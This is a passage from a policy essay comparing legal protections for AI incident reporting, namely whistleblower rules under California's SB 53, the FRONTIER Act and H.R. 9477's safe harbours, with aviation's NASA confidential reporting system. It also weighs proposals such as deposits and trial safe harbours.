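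California's whistleblower laws protect only some employees who report AI safety risks. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees who report safety risks or breaches of the law, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, and entitles employees who win in court to their legal fees. But its special protection covers only staff whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and they must be reporting either a danger that stems from a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 itself. If the emergency office was right that the Hugging Face attack fell below the law's threshold, an employee who reported the message board in May could not have been sure that these rules covered her. California's general whistleblower law might still have helped if she believed that the company was breaking the law.

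Whistleblower rules protect people who report what their company did wrong, whereas just culture protects people who report their own honest mistakes. If an engineer admits that she misjudged an alert, whistleblower rules don't stop a manager from disciplining her for the mistake itself. EU aviation law forbids employers to penalise staff for honest mistakes that they report. None of the AI laws or proposals in this section contains such a rule.

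The FRONTIER Act would let employees report to the Commerce Department in confidence, but it has no whistleblower protection, so they would have to rely on other laws if their employers identified them. It would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and courts might have to decide whether it also overrides any of California's protections for employees.

### Whether companies should get a pilot's protection

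In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, recalls reporting to NASA that he had entered restricted airspace in California because another radio call drowned out part of his instructions. He thinks AI developers also need somewhere to admit failures, but he objects that SAFE, which governments could only observe, has no neutral public body like NASA. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies immunity after that summer's disclosures. Flores added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without any report, whereas the public learns of an AI incident only when a company chooses to disclose it. Accascina called this a good point and answered that SAFE would at least create a common record.

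Flores is right that the two offers differ. NASA's waiver covers an individual's inadvertent violation, while H.R. 9477 would cover some of the richest companies in the world, no matter how many incidents they had already reported, and makes no exception for recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing. A developer that knowingly ran a dangerous test could report the result and keep its own account out of a criminal trial. Congress could copy ASAP's exclusion of reckless and deliberate conduct, but someone would then have to judge each case. The bill's defenders can fairly answer that it does not waive any penalty. Prosecutors and plaintiffs would still have the log and every other record, and would lose only the report that the law required the company to write.

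Secrecy could also hide negligence. Suppose a developer had reported five similar break-ins before the one at the clinic and repaired nothing. Those reports would be the clearest proof that it knew of the danger, but the patients could not use them. They would have to reconstruct the earlier incidents from logs that the developer might have deleted, since the bill sets no retention period. The government would know about all six incidents, but it could use the reports to regulate the developer only to address a risk to national security or public safety. Judges could read that exception to allow almost any order to repair a fault, or very few.

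This objection is stronger than the one about wealth, and a fixed retention period would partly answer it by keeping the earlier logs available. A judge could also be allowed to release old reports to a plaintiff who can't prove the company's knowledge in any other way, as in the Cali air crash case. Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential while making their lessons public, with narrow exceptions that someone outside the company reviews. The FRONTIER Act's yearly summary for Congress would be anonymous and aggregated, so it might reveal a common fault but not which developer kept repeating it.

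Companies object that reporting incidents hurts them more than staying silent. Arnold and Llerena observe that while reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. They would require all developers to report, accept a short notice while the company is still containing the incident, and let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that no company suffers for looking hard for incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends safe harbours from liability, but also describes an alternative that needs no immunity, in which developers would pay a deposit when they joined a reporting scheme and get it back in stages as they took part in good faith. This would penalise silence without taking any evidence away from victims, though someone would have to judge good faith, and a very rich company might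 hardly notice losing the money.

GovAI's suggestion of trial safe harbours has an advantage over writing immunity straight into a statute, because regulators could end a trial that didn't work. They could protect some developers first, then search a sample of preserved logs from all developers for unreported incidents. If the protected developers had reported no larger a share of their incidents than the others, there would be little reason to continue their immunity. The search would depend on GovAI's other recommendation, that regulators specify what developers must preserve, because a developer that kept no logs would appear to have had no incidents.
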